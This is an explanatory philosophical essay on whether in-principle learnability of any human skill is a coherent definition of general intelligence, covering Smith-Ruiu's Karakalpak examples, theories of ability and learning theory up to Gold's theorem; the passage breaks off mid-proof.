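# Whether "able in principle to learn any human skill" is a coherent standard for general intelligence

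## Where the learnability definition came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI whose abilities would span the full range of human thought. Chess engines and speech recognisers are narrow, since each does one kind of job. Beyond that contrast, researchers disagree about what the term means. Some definitions set a performance standard, under which a system is an AGI if it can already do what people can do. Others set a standard of in-principle learnability, under which a system is generally intelligent if it could learn any skill a human could learn, whether or not it has the skill now. A machine that knows no Welsh fails a performance standard that includes Welsh, but it may still meet a learnability standard if it could learn Welsh.

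The learnability wording is at least two decades old. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued for building "educable systems" that could learn, or be taught, any job humans do. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues took that as a pragmatic goal for their field. By July 2022 the opening line of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described AGI as the ability "to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human being can", and Google Cloud's *What is artificial general intelligence* has almost the same phrase.

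The learnability definition was not new when the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu arrived at it in spring 2025. He began by attacking the performance standard, then worked out what its defenders should have said. His two essays also provide some unusually awkward test cases.

### The argument from Karakalpak

Smith-Ruiu, who teaches the history and philosophy of science at the Université Paris Cité, asked ChatGPT to define AGI and started from its answer, a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". In his online newsletter, The Hinternet (2025), he argued that nobody could ever hope to have such a system, and that anyone who announced one would be deciding arbitrarily which tasks to count.

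Smith-Ruiu's main example is Karakalpak, a Turkic language with about 870,000 speakers, most of them in one province of Uzbekistan. In March 2025, he reports, ChatGPT was very good at helping him with Russian and Latin but much worse with Karakalpak and Chuvash, another Turkic language. It repeated information he had just typed in or made things up, sometimes presenting Turkish examples as Karakalpak or Chuvash. The Chinese model DeepSeek did noticeably better on the languages of Inner Asia. Speaking Karakalpak is an intellectual task that humans can do, so ChatGPT was not an AGI at that date, and few people would dispute that. Smith-Ruiu expected the gap to close, and thought an AI would probably be able to analyse a well-written Karakalpak sentence competently by 2027.

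Karakalpak blends gradually into neighbouring languages, and there could easily be a village whose speech has no name and is neither clearly Karakalpak nor clearly another language. Speaking that way is still something humans do, so the definition covers it, and an AI that had mastered textbook Karakalpak would still have another task to learn.

Smith-Ruiu anticipates the defender's reply that engineers could quickly reconfigure the system to handle the village too. He says that infinitely many such reconfigurations are possible. If a system gets credit for all of them in advance, then a system that knows only English is already an AGI, because somebody could reconfigure it for Russian or Chinese, and everyone would call that a stretch. In his view, the only difference between lacking Russian and lacking the village's speech is political, because Russian is an imperial language with centuries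 of standardisation behind it. "Tasks don't become 'more real' because more people perform them," he writes. What we call "French" or "Lithuanian" seems solid because of dictionaries, spelling reforms and marked term papers.

The claim about reality seems right. If a definition includes every human task, a task can't be left out because few people perform it. The claim that only politics separates the two cases is weaker. A system that could already use standard Karakalpak would have little more to learn to understand the village's speech, since Smith-Ruiu says the neighbouring forms of speech are mutually comprehensible, while a system that could use only English would have much more to learn to understand Russian. The two cases also differ in how much text a machine could learn from. Politics may explain why Russian has a large written record and the village has none, but the lack of text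 is still a practical obstacle.

He then turns from the village to the household. Five-year-old twins, riding through the country with their mother, start calling cows "bows", to rhyme with "cows", and keep using the word because she reacts to it. Two lovers say "I'm cleepy" as they drift off at night. A literal translator might render this as "I'm sleepy, and I love you", but Smith-Ruiu points out that the phrase does not join two statements, and that a touch or a breath could express the second half just as well. He regards such cases as the essence of language, and contracts and board minutes as late, specialised uses of a capacity that humans evolved for sharing feeling. He draws on a theory that speech grew out of grooming as a way for primates to maintain bonds at a distance, though he does not insist on its details.

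At this point the essay contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that no machine could already be able to do every human task, because the tasks are endless, many have no name, and new ones appear every day. This argument needs no theory of language, only the premise that small tasks are tasks. The second is about what language is for. If the point of "cleepy" is the affection, then a system that used the word correctly might still be missing the thing that matters. A definition in terms of learning is suited to answering the first argument but doesn't help with the second, because a machine that learned to say "bow" at the right moment would be open to the same complaint.

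Smith-Ruiu allows one way in which AGI might be possible, and he dreads it. If recording devices were everywhere and implants transmitted from the brain, an AI could know the rules of every private game as soon as the players did, and could "play along". This is a larger concession than it looks, because it suggests that an AI is kept from learning the games people play in the bedroom mostly by lack of access, and that it would play them well enough if it had the evidence.

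### "In principle" and "learning"

Readers objected, and Smith-Ruiu accepted their objection in a follow-up essay in The Hinternet. He wrote that AGI's defenders never mean the definition he had attacked. He said they would do better to require only that the system be "capable in principle of learning to perform" whatever intellectual tasks people "could do".

The revision replaces "performing" with "learning to perform" and puts "in principle" in front of it, which requires less of the machine today. It also changes what humans "can do" to what they "could do", which arguably extends the definition to tasks that nobody has yet thought of.

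Under the revised definition, an AGI need not know Karakalpak beforehand. On first meeting the language, the system would have to analyse its sounds and grammar, make educated guesses about its syntax and learn to communicate in it, "just as a human linguist might". Smith-Ruiu grants that in principle the same goes for the private speech of a single bedroom. He then adds the case of a healer in the mountains of inland Madagascar who administers potions in a ritual and in complete secrecy. Unlike the village's speakers, the healer does not want anyone to watch. An AGI would still only have to be able to learn what he does, not know it already.

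The comparison with a linguist fixes a real defect in the original definition, which, read literally, excludes humans too, since nobody speaks every language or practises every craft. If people are general, it is because they can learn the skills they lack. According to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), definitions based on learning also have an obvious measure, the speed at which a system adapts to new tasks, while definitions based on performance require an ever-growing list of benchmarks. However, Smith-Ruiu's wording does not mention speed, and "in principle" seems to make it irrelevant.

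"Alright, fine," he says of the revised definition, and then wants to know why nobody states it consistently. Two complaints follow.

The first objection is that defenders switch between "could" and "can". They call a system general because of what it could learn, then talk as though generality depended on what it can do, with a short list of tasks in mind. The objection is too strong if applied to everyone, since Wikipedia and Google Cloud explicitly used the word "learn", but examples are easy to find. TechTarget's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* says in one sentence that an AGI faced with an unfamiliar task "could find a solution", and in the next that the intention is for it to perform any task a human is capable of. Nilsson made a similar move in 2005. Alongside his call for educable systems, he proposed an "employment test", quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*,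 that measures progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs machines can acceptably perform rather than by what they can learn.

Smith-Ruiu also objects to the choice of tasks. He says that when people talk about what humans "can" do, they imagine the work of educated Westerners at desks. They count the abilities of the man who fills in Excel files and applies for promotions, and leave out those of the Malagasy healer. He calls the motive ideological and says that if we value in ourselves only what we are building machines to do, we have arranged our own defeat. He offers no evidence about anyone's motives, but his narrower point, that definitions of AGI carry a hidden choice of people and tasks, has support elsewhere. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three unstated parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive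 tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a prominent proposal, sets its bar at the versatility of "a well-educated adult", a standard presumably not modelled on the healer. But it states that it concerns human-level AI, not economically valuable AI, so it would be unfair to say that its subject is office work.

Smith-Ruiu also admits that he dropped a word from the definition he began with, which said "any intellectual task". He could use the example of the boys who tease their mother only because he had left out "intellectual". He stands by his argument anyway, saying that people want to make a name for themselves or prove a stepfather wrong, not to perform intellectual tasks. Even a boy who wins a world competition for adding four-digit numbers, he says, is working with his glands at least as much as with his neurons.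 On this view, calling a task purely intellectual separates it from people's reasons for doing it.

That may be true of why people do things, but it does not restore the missing word. A defender can fairly say that the definition concerns the adding, not the joy of winning. The twins are a mixed case. Swapping one consonant for another is a small intellectual task, and so is knowing when the joke will get a laugh. Wanting to make their mother laugh is not an intellectual task, and no system fails either definition for lacking that wish. The healer's case is less affected, because preparing and giving potions is a skill on almost any reading, although how much of it is "intellectual" is debatable.

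### How a language model comes to know something

Whether a system like ChatGPT "could learn" a village's speech depends on what learning means for such a system. ChatGPT is built on a language model, which is a neural network. The network is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, the function produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions.

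Developers then train the network on an enormous collection of writing. At each step, the training program compares the network's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts all the weights slightly to make that word more probable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage, called pre-training, involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In further rounds, developers train the model on chosen examples, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones.

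The model learns Russian by having its weights shaped by a great deal of Russian text, without anyone entering a grammar. It learns less of a language when there is little text to train on, and Bengio and colleagues note that current systems underperform in languages that are less common in their training data. This probably also explains the Turkish that turned up in Smith-Ruiu's Karakalpak. Turkish is related to Karakalpak and has far more writing, so a model trained on little Karakalpak would tend to fall back on Turkish.

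After all this, a model can take in something new in two main ways. Suppose a linguist visits the unnamed village and comes home with three hundred sentences, their translations and some notes on the verb endings.

She can paste all her notes from the village into her request and have the model translate a three-hundred-and-first sentence. This is in-context learning. The model computes its answer from the notes and its existing weights, which don't change. After the conversation, it can't use the notes unless software saves them and supplies them again. A system that searches a database and copies the results into the request uses a version of the same method. The method is quick and inexpensive, but it is limited by how much text the model can take in at once and how well it uses that text.

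Alternatively, engineers can turn her sentences into training examples and keep adjusting the weights. This is further training, and the form developers use most often is called fine-tuning. The change lasts and benefits every later user of the altered model. Further training also takes more work and usually more data, can damage abilities the model already had, and, strictly speaking, produces a different set of weights.

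Smith-Ruiu's word "reconfigure" covers both procedures, and his argument changes depending on which one he means. When he complained that ChatGPT recycled the information he had fed it, he was describing a failed attempt at learning in context, because the model could not extend his material. Under the revised definition, that failure matters more than the model's original ignorance of Karakalpak. But it is one user's experience of one product in March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

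Adams and colleagues had already tried to make this distinction by requiring that a system take on new tasks without a programmer reworking it. The system may change its own structure, even dramatically, but it has to make the changes itself. They compared the alternative to performing brain surgery on a person for each new sort of task. Learning in context meets this requirement fairly comfortably, while fine-tuning by a team of engineers looks much more like the surgery. But the distinction is not sharp. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) argues that "the human has been moved, not removed", because even prompting and retrieval depend on human choices about what to supply and how.

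### What the revision costs

Under the revised definition, none of the examples in the first essay is a counterexample, because the system could learn whatever it lacks. It doesn't know the village's speech and has never heard "cleepy", but it could learn both. It could also learn from the healer if he let anyone watch. Failing on a particular day doesn't count against the claim, which is only about what the system could learn.

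The original definition requires a system to perform every human task, while the revision requires only that, for each task, there is some course of learning after which the system performs it. If nothing limits what that learning may include, the condition is very easy to satisfy. Engineers could train the system on a million recordings from the village, or replace all its weights with those of a better model, and call the result learning. Even an untrained network might qualify. Smith-Ruiu's English-only AGI raises the same problem, and he had presented it as an absurdity in an earlier essay, before he supplied his opponents with the words "in principle".

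We hold a human linguist to a stricter standard. When we say that she could learn the village's language, we mean roughly that she could do it in a year or so by living there, with the brain she has. That claim would be proved false if she went and learned nothing. Does "able in principle to learn" make a similarly testable claim about a machine, or does it avoid the counterexamples only because it no longer rules anything out?

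## What "can in principle learn" has to specify

On its own, "able in principle to learn" rules out very little, because what a thing can do depends on which facts about it we hold fixed, and the phrase doesn't specify them. For example, the philosopher David Lewis argued in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that a time traveller both can and can't kill his own grandfather, depending on which facts we count.

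Lewis's example was speaking Finnish. An ape can't do it, because its larynx and nervous system won't allow it. Lewis's larynx and nervous system would, so in that sense he could speak Finnish. But he had never learned the language, and he warned readers not to take him "along to Helsinki as your interpreter". On his account, to say that something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which ones. "Is able to" and "has the capacity to" are just as flexible as "can". We may count the lack of training or ignore it, as long as we do the same throughout an argument.

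To judge what a machine can learn "in principle", we have to ignore some facts about its situation, but the phrase doesn't specify which. Presumably we ignore its lack of training in Karakalpak. It is less clear whether we also ignore the lack of a teacher, the size of its memory or the current values of its weights. If we ignore enough facts, even an ape can in principle learn to speak Finnish, since it could do so with a different larynx and brain.

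A list of facts is still not quite enough. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Garrett and Joaquin, 2026) presents essays for the fiftieth anniversary of Lewis's paper, including one in which Garrett argues that compatibility is too weak a relation. Speaking Finnish without ever having learned it involves no contradiction, so by Lewis's test even the untrained Lewis can speak it. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with Donald Trump's being president, but nobody is able to speak Finnish relative to that fact. A useful claim about learning therefore has to be that the learner would succeed given certain materials and time, not merely that its success would involve no contradiction.

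Garrett also reports the philosopher James Van Cleve's complaint that on Lewis's view there is no answer to whether a man threatened by a crocodile can escape, because he can relative to some facts and can't relative to others. In practice, we know that the facts that matter are how far away the crocodile is and how fast the man runs. People don't agree on which facts matter for general intelligence, so anyone who claims that a system can in principle learn any human skill has to specify them.

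### Being able to learn and having learned

Aristotle already distinguished being able to learn from having learned. In *De Anima* II.5 he describes three senses in which we may call a person a knower. The first applies to any person, because human beings are the kind of creature that can acquire knowledge. The second applies to someone who has learned to read and write but is not doing so at the moment, and the third to someone who is using that knowledge now, such as by recognising a letter as an A. An illiterate person needs teaching to become literate, whereas a literate person needs only to want to read, provided nothing gets in the way.

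Modern philosophers draw a different distinction, between general and specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. Standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. Someone who has never played has neither, although she might learn. A machine that is merely able to learn Karakalpak resembles the person who has never played, so it is in a weaker position than the player without a racquet.

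In *Potentiality and Possibility* (2010), Barbara Vetter describes that weaker position as an iterated potentiality, a potential to acquire a potential. She can't play the violin and neither can her desk, but she, unlike the desk, could learn. A thing has a one-step potentiality for an outcome if it has the potential to bring about that outcome. It has a two-step potentiality if it has the potential to be such that something has a one-step potentiality for the outcome, and so on. Vetter sets no finite limit on the number of steps.

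Because that definition says "something", an iterated potentiality can end in an object other than the one that had it. A violin teacher's skill shows in another person's playing, and a red dye's potentiality shows in the look of a shirt. Vetter needs this breadth because she wants to build a theory of everything that is possible, but a definition of general intelligence has to be much narrower. An AI company has an iterated potentiality for fluent Karakalpak because it could build a model that speaks it. The company's current model arguably has one too, if engineers could use its output to train a better model. Even the desk might have an iterated potentiality for playing the violin, if someone could sell it to pay for lessons. A definition of general intelligence has to require that the learner itself ends up with the skill, after changes that leave it the same learner.

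Vetter's account also explains why the evidence has to be part of the claim. A key that can open a particular door loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key is unchanged. Vetter treats the power as belonging primarily to the key and the door together. Learning is often like this. An apprentice who could have learned the Malagasy healer's ritual by watching him can no longer do so once he has died without a successor, although her brain has not changed.

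Researchers on language models make a distinction similar to Aristotle's. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if suitable prompting or steering the model's internal activity brings it out, and absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A model with a latent ability in Karakalpak resembles Aristotle's literate person who happens not to be reading. It has already learned the language, so succeeding with a better prompt is no evidence that it could learn anything else.

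### The claim as a schema

With these points in place, a claim of learnability has five blanks to fill:

> Learner S, given evidence E and budget B, reaches level L at skill K.

S is the system being judged, plus a statement of which changes still leave it the same system. E is whatever it gets to learn from. B covers time, computation, memory and the number of attempts. L must include a standard for reliability as well as quality, since a learner that produces one good sentence in a thousand hasn't learned the language.

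The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar template for theories of ability, which it calls the modal analysis. On this analysis, someone has an ability if she exercises it in some possible situation that meets a condition C, and the theories differ in what they put for C. Here, E, B and the limits on S specify C.

Budget and level matter even for claims about what a model can do today. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a given model solves them within a computational budget. For some tasks that probability is practically zero, for others it exceeds a threshold of reliable success, and the rest fall in between. Whether the model "can" solve a task in the middle group depends on where we set the threshold, and a larger budget might move the task across it.

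### Which "any"?

The schema describes one learner and one skill, but the definition speaks of any human skill. That can mean at least three things:

- For each skill, there is some system that could learn it.
- There is one system that could learn each skill.
- There is one system that could learn all the skills and have them together.

A set of narrow machines is enough to make "for each skill, some system" true. One machine learns chess, another learns to transcribe speech, and engineers build a new one whenever they need it. Nobody would call that set generally intelligent. People care about whether a single system could learn each skill, so we have to choose the system S before we know the skill K.

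A fixed list of skills weakens this requirement, because engineers could put all the specialists in one box, with a switch to send each request to the right one, and call the box a single system. They couldn't include a specialist in the next word that the twins from Smith-Ruiu's essay will invent to tease their mother, because that word doesn't exist yet. Unlike a large collection of specialists, a general learner can also learn skills that nobody had in mind when they built it.

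Having all the skills together is much harder than being able to learn each one. A linguist who needs a year per language could learn any one of the world's several thousand languages, but she'd learn perhaps forty in a working life. Some abilities also exclude each other. Garrett's example is that a healthy person can sit or stand, but can't do both at once. If human tasks are endless, as Smith-Ruiu says, no finite system could store a separate skill for each of them. The "all together" reading therefore fails for both people and machines, and defenders of the definition should say that they don't mean it. A weaker version still matters in practice, because further training in Karakalpak may damage a model's Chuvash, and a model that learns from notes in its prompt has room for only a limited number of them.

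Where the budget comes in the sentence also matters. "For each skill, some budget is enough" lets a machine take a week to learn Karakalpak and a million years to learn the next language. "There is a budget that is enough for every skill" sets a single limit for all skills, though that limit could still be absurdly large. Phrases like "could eventually learn" usually express the first claim, which is weaker, but listeners tend to hear the second.

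The human half of the definition has the same ambiguity. "Any skill a human could learn" presumably means any skill that some human could learn. A person who can't hear differences in pitch may never learn to tune a violin by ear, and most people could not become world-class gymnasts at any age. Probably no single person could learn every skill that some person could. A machine that met the definition could then learn a wider range of skills than any individual, which is a demanding standard for something supposedly modeled on ordinary human intelligence.

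### Too easy and too hard

If E can be anything, it can include a finished program for the skill. "Learning" Karakalpak then means loading the program, and any programmable computer meets the standard, even a 1980s home computer if the budget allows enough extra memory. The only substantive condition left is that a program for the skill must exist, and that depends on the skill rather than the computer.

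Unlimited changes to S have the same effect. If engineers may rebuild the system for each new skill, then the engineers are doing the learning. But forbidding all changes would also be wrong, because learning a language changes a person's brain. We need some way to distinguish changes that count as learning from changes that replace the system with a different one.

In Lewis's time-travel paper, a demon creates a man called Fred out of thin air. Much later, the demon destroys another man, Sam, at the moment he comes to resemble the newly created Fred in every detail. Lewis denies that Sam has travelled back in time and lived on as Fred, although it looks that way, because nothing about Fred came from Sam. He says that for the stages of a life to belong to one person, change should be mostly gradual and not too great overall, and each stage should depend causally on the one before. Lewis was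 writing about people, and software engineers don't have to adopt his test, but it gives sensible results for models. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights in small steps, so the result depends on what was there before. If the weights of a better model are copied in instead, the result doesn't depend on the old weights at all, just as Fred doesn't depend on Sam. Years of retraining that left hardly anything of the original would be a borderline case.

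The schema also helps with the English-only system from Smith-Ruiu's first essay in The Hinternet, which engineers could "quickly reconfigure" for Russian. "Quickly" sets a budget without giving a number, and "reconfigure" leaves open what happens to S and who does the work. If the engineers swap in a bilingual model, the English-only system has learned nothing. If they train the original system further on a million Russian books, it has learned Russian, but from so much evidence that this is only weak evidence it could learn the speech of Smith-Ruiu's village, which has no books. If they leave the weights alone and put a Russian grammar and a dictionary in its prompt, it might well fail. But if it succeeded, that would be real evidence of an ability to learn languages, and we'd have good reason to expect something similar with the village's speech.

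The absurdity that Smith-Ruiu pointed out is real, but it comes from leaving S, E and B open. A defender of the definition can escape it by limiting them, provided the limits set for Russian also apply to the village.

The opposite mistake is to require success whatever the evidence, even if there is none. Suppose two villages differ only in their word for a cow, which is "bow" in one and "dow" in the other. A learner that has had no contact with either village has no basis for treating them differently, so whatever word it chooses will be wrong in at least one. More intelligence or computing time wouldn't help, and a human linguist would do no better. Some skills do improve with thought alone, as when a chess player who knows the rules gets better by analysing positions. But the definition covers every human skill, so a learner with no evidence fails it if there is even one arbitrary word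 it can't learn.

Both problems arise because the claim doesn't specify the evidence E from which S must learn K. The claim is trivial if S only has to learn K from some possible E, since E could contain the finished answers, and impossible to satisfy if S has to learn K from every possible E, since E could be empty. A claim worth testing needs a rule for choosing E that excludes finished answers but includes the arbitrary facts that nobody could guess. One candidate is the evidence a human learner would get.

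It also helps to know how much of a result came from E and how much was in S already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprised it is by the correct answer, in bits: the lower the probability it had given that answer, the more bits. They add these up over the whole training set. Then they subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

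> excess description length = total surprise during training − (number of examples × the finished model's average surprise on new ones)

Suppose a model's loss averages 3 bits per word on 1,000 translated words when it first sees them, and 1 bit per word on new words after training. The excess is 3,000 − 1,000, or 2,000 bits, which is roughly how much useful regularity the model learned from the data. If the translations were random, the excess would be close to zero, because memorising them would not help the model predict new ones.

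The measure addresses the difficulty of telling a latent ability from an absent one. The two can look exactly alike before training, and in both cases scores may rise afterwards. A little data may be enough to bring out a latent ability, while teaching a new one means putting information into the model that it lacked. The figure depends on the training method and the order of the examples, so it describes S and its training method together, not a fixed property of the language.

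### What it is for a model to have a capability

We still need a criterion for when a model has reached L, rather than only appearing to. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, draw on the philosophy of human ability to propose one. They start from a view they think most machine-learning researchers hold implicitly, that a model can do something if there are some background conditions in which it does it reliably. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. Reliability matters because a program that outputs words at random will occasionally produce a perfect answer to any question.

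Harding and Sharadin think that reliable success is still not enough, because it may be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 plus 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Someone may sort Ming vases from forgeries perfectly because he has already seen them all labelled, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition. They also cite work showing that BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using crude shortcuts, such as assuming that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. When the testers wrote examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, BERT's scores fell.

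Their remedy revives the conditional analysis of ability, an old idea that a person can do something exactly when she would do it if she tried. For a model, "trying" means only that doing the task is the best explanation of its output. One way to check is to change the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The evaluator discards the answers that fail this check and asks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If few answers are left, the evaluator should be wary of the result.

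Philosophers have objected to the conditional analysis for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, yet presumably she had the ability. Harding and Sharadin largely avoid this problem by requiring reliable success over many attempts. The case of someone who can't try is harder. Keith Lehrer imagined a man with such a horror of red sweets that he can't choose one. If he chose one, he would pick it up, so the analysis credits him with an ability he lacks. Harding and Sharadin describe a model whose safety training ensures that it wouldn't attempt hate speech under any prompt. We'd want to say that the training had removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

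Harding and Sharadin offer a repair from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action be practically available to the agent such that, if she tried it, she would do the thing. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. The repair handles the perfectly trained model, but it makes ability depend on how likely the model is to act, and they had wanted to keep competence separate from performance. A related objection in the encyclopedia is that Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain availability without relying on ability again.

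Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a more practical problem with language learning. Their check needs changes to the input that shouldn't affect the answer, but almost any change to a sentence should affect its translation, so half of the check is missing. An evaluator could instead look inside the model or test it on sentences nobody has written before.

The account is awkward to apply to learning. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its parameters and architecture, so fine-tuning produces a new model. Taken literally, this means that no model ever learns a skill by further training, because the model that has the skill afterwards is a different one. They do allow that if very little fine-tuning is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. But they also regard the boundaries of a model as largely a matter of convention, and propose that whatever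 stays fixed across all the evaluations should count as part of it. A defender of learnability can therefore argue that if the same automatic training procedure runs for every skill, with nobody redesigning it in between, S can be the weights and the procedure together, and S in that sense does learn.

Learning in context has the reverse problem. If a grammar of Karakalpak in the prompt counts as a background condition, then a model that translates well with the grammar is already able to translate Karakalpak, and the difference between learning and performing disappears. Harding and Sharadin's check excludes prompts that contain the answer for the model to copy, but a grammar doesn't contain the translation. Nor would the check exclude a finished translation program that the model ran, since the program's output would change with the sentence. The schema therefore has to list E separately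 from the wording of the prompt and set limits on E that can't be derived from testing the outputs.

### Karakalpak three ways

Let K be translating written Karakalpak into English. The same skill gives a trivial claim, an impossible one and one that could turn out either way:

| | Trivial | Impossible | With content |
|---|---|---|---|
| **S** | Any computer, with any changes | Any learner with no prior contact with Karakalpak or related languages | One named model, with its weights frozen |
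| **E** | A finished translation program | Nothing | A grammar, a dictionary and 300 translated sentences |
| **B** | Unlimited | Unlimited | One week of computing and one final attempt |
| **L** | Whatever the program achieves | Accurate translation of new sentences | Two fluent speakers accept 160 of 200 new translations |

The numbers in the last column are only examples. The test would also need a run without E, because a current model has probably seen some Karakalpak in training, along with a great deal of Turkish. If it translated 155 sentences acceptably without the materials and 165 with them, it would have passed while learning very little. A low score without the materials wouldn't prove the ability was absent, as Donoway and colleagues point out, so the testers should also try the model with three or four sample sentences. If those alone raised its score to 165, they probably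 brought out Karakalpak the model had already learned. The unnamed village would make a cleaner test, if its speech differed enough from anything in the training data.

If the model failed, its defenders could reasonably propose a weaker claim, such as one that allows a thousand sentences or a month of computing, but they would have to withdraw their original claim.

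## What mathematical learning theory permits

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people think of themselves as general but that human intelligence is highly specialised, and he cited our weakness at chess compared with computers as evidence. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but wrote that a general architecture is in theory "capable of learning anything computable" given enough time, memory and data. He described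 human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and has an unlimited tape to write on. A task is computable if some Turing machine can do it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that a single Turing machine can simulate any other, given that machine's rules on its tape. Ordinary computers have this property, called universality, except that their memory is limited.

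LeCun answered in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he wrote with Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal, but argue that universality would make little difference. With finite memory, time and attention, they write, "we handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

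Simple counting supports the claim that a brain can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that answers yes or no to every string of 100 bits must cover 2^100 strings, or about 10^30. Almost all such rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, because there are far fewer short descriptions than rules. No brain could store one of these lists, and neither could all the world's computers together.

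However, a definition based on human skills covers only functions that fit in a human brain, so the vast number of other functions doesn't matter. The counting argument is a good reason not to call humans universal, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't learn everything a human can. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. That is a problem for a system that has to learn all the tasks together, but Hassabis claimed only that a system could learn any one of them.

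### Running a program and finding it

If translating Karakalpak is computable, then some program does it, and universality guarantees only that the machine could run that program. To learn Karakalpak, a system has to find such a program, or a good enough substitute, from the evidence it gets. A 1980s home computer with extra memory is as universal as a modern data centre, but it can't learn Karakalpak unless somebody writes a learning program for it. Hassabis does mention data, but "enough" doesn't limit what the data may contain, so the problem of finished answers returns.

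Neural networks have a similar gap. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) illustrates the difference with a 1992 result by Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden units and one output has weights that classify a given set of examples correctly, so no known method can do this quickly in every case. This is a worst-case result, and engineers successfully train much larger networks every day, but it shows that the existence of suitable weights doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

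Some critics reject an earlier step in the argument from universality. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can build will capture. They dispute the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, roughly the idea that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. If they are right, there may be no program for some human skills. We don't need a claim nearly that strong here, because universality would not establish that every human skill is learnable even if every one were computable.

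No single learning program can learn everything computable. For any program that reads a sequence of zeros and ones and always predicts the next digit, there is a computable sequence on which it gets every digit wrong, however much data it sees. We can compute this sequence by running the program and writing down the opposite of each prediction. Another program could predict the sequence perfectly by running the first one and reversing its answers, but a different sequence would defeat that program in the same way.

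Hassabis wrote about an architecture, not a program, so he could reply that the same hardware can run whichever program a sequence requires. But then somebody has to choose the program, and the claim is only that some learner exists for each skill. A set of narrow machines would also satisfy that claim. The mathematical argument doesn't show that any actual human skill is unlearnable, because people don't build their languages by reversing the guesses of a particular program.

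### Learnability belongs to a class

In learning theory, Karakalpak is trivially learnable. A program that always prints a complete grammar of Karakalpak counts as having learned the language, because it gives the right answer after hearing an hour of Karakalpak, even though it would give the same answer after an hour of Finnish or birdsong.

For this reason, mathematicians apply the word "learnable" to a hypothesis class, the set of possible rules or languages from which the learner must pick the right one. A class is learnable if a single learner would succeed no matter which member is the right one. The constant program fails if the class contains more than one language.

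Any single language, however complex, is learnable by a program that always gives that language as its answer. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, shows how often researchers have missed this. Several had written that certain languages are unlearnable because their grammar is so complex, for example because they have relative clauses. The difficulty comes from how the languages in a class overlap. Even an infinite class is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sentence, because one sentence is then enough to identify the right language.

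A claim that a system could learn any human skill is therefore about a class of skills, and whoever makes the claim must describe that class. Learning Karakalpak is evidence of generality only to the extent that the same system would have learned a different language in its place.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold published a model of learning that he hoped would help explain how children acquire language. He treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears an endless series of sentences from one language in a known class, in any order and with repeats allowed, and every sentence of the language appears at least once. Nobody corrects the learner or gives it examples of sentences outside the language. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It has identified the language "in the limit" if from some point on its guess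 is always right, even if it doesn't know that it has succeeded.

Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite language. To see why, suppose herders call their cows by repeating "ho". In language 1, the only call is "ho". In language 2, a caller may say "ho" once or twice, in language 3 up to three times, and so on. Another language allows any number of repetitions.

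Now we try to fool the learner:

1. We play it nothing but "ho" until it guesses language 1. If it never does, we go on forever, and it has failed to learn language 1.
2. We add "ho ho" and play both calls until it guesses language 2, which it must do for the same reason.
3. We add "ho ho ho", and continue in this way without end.

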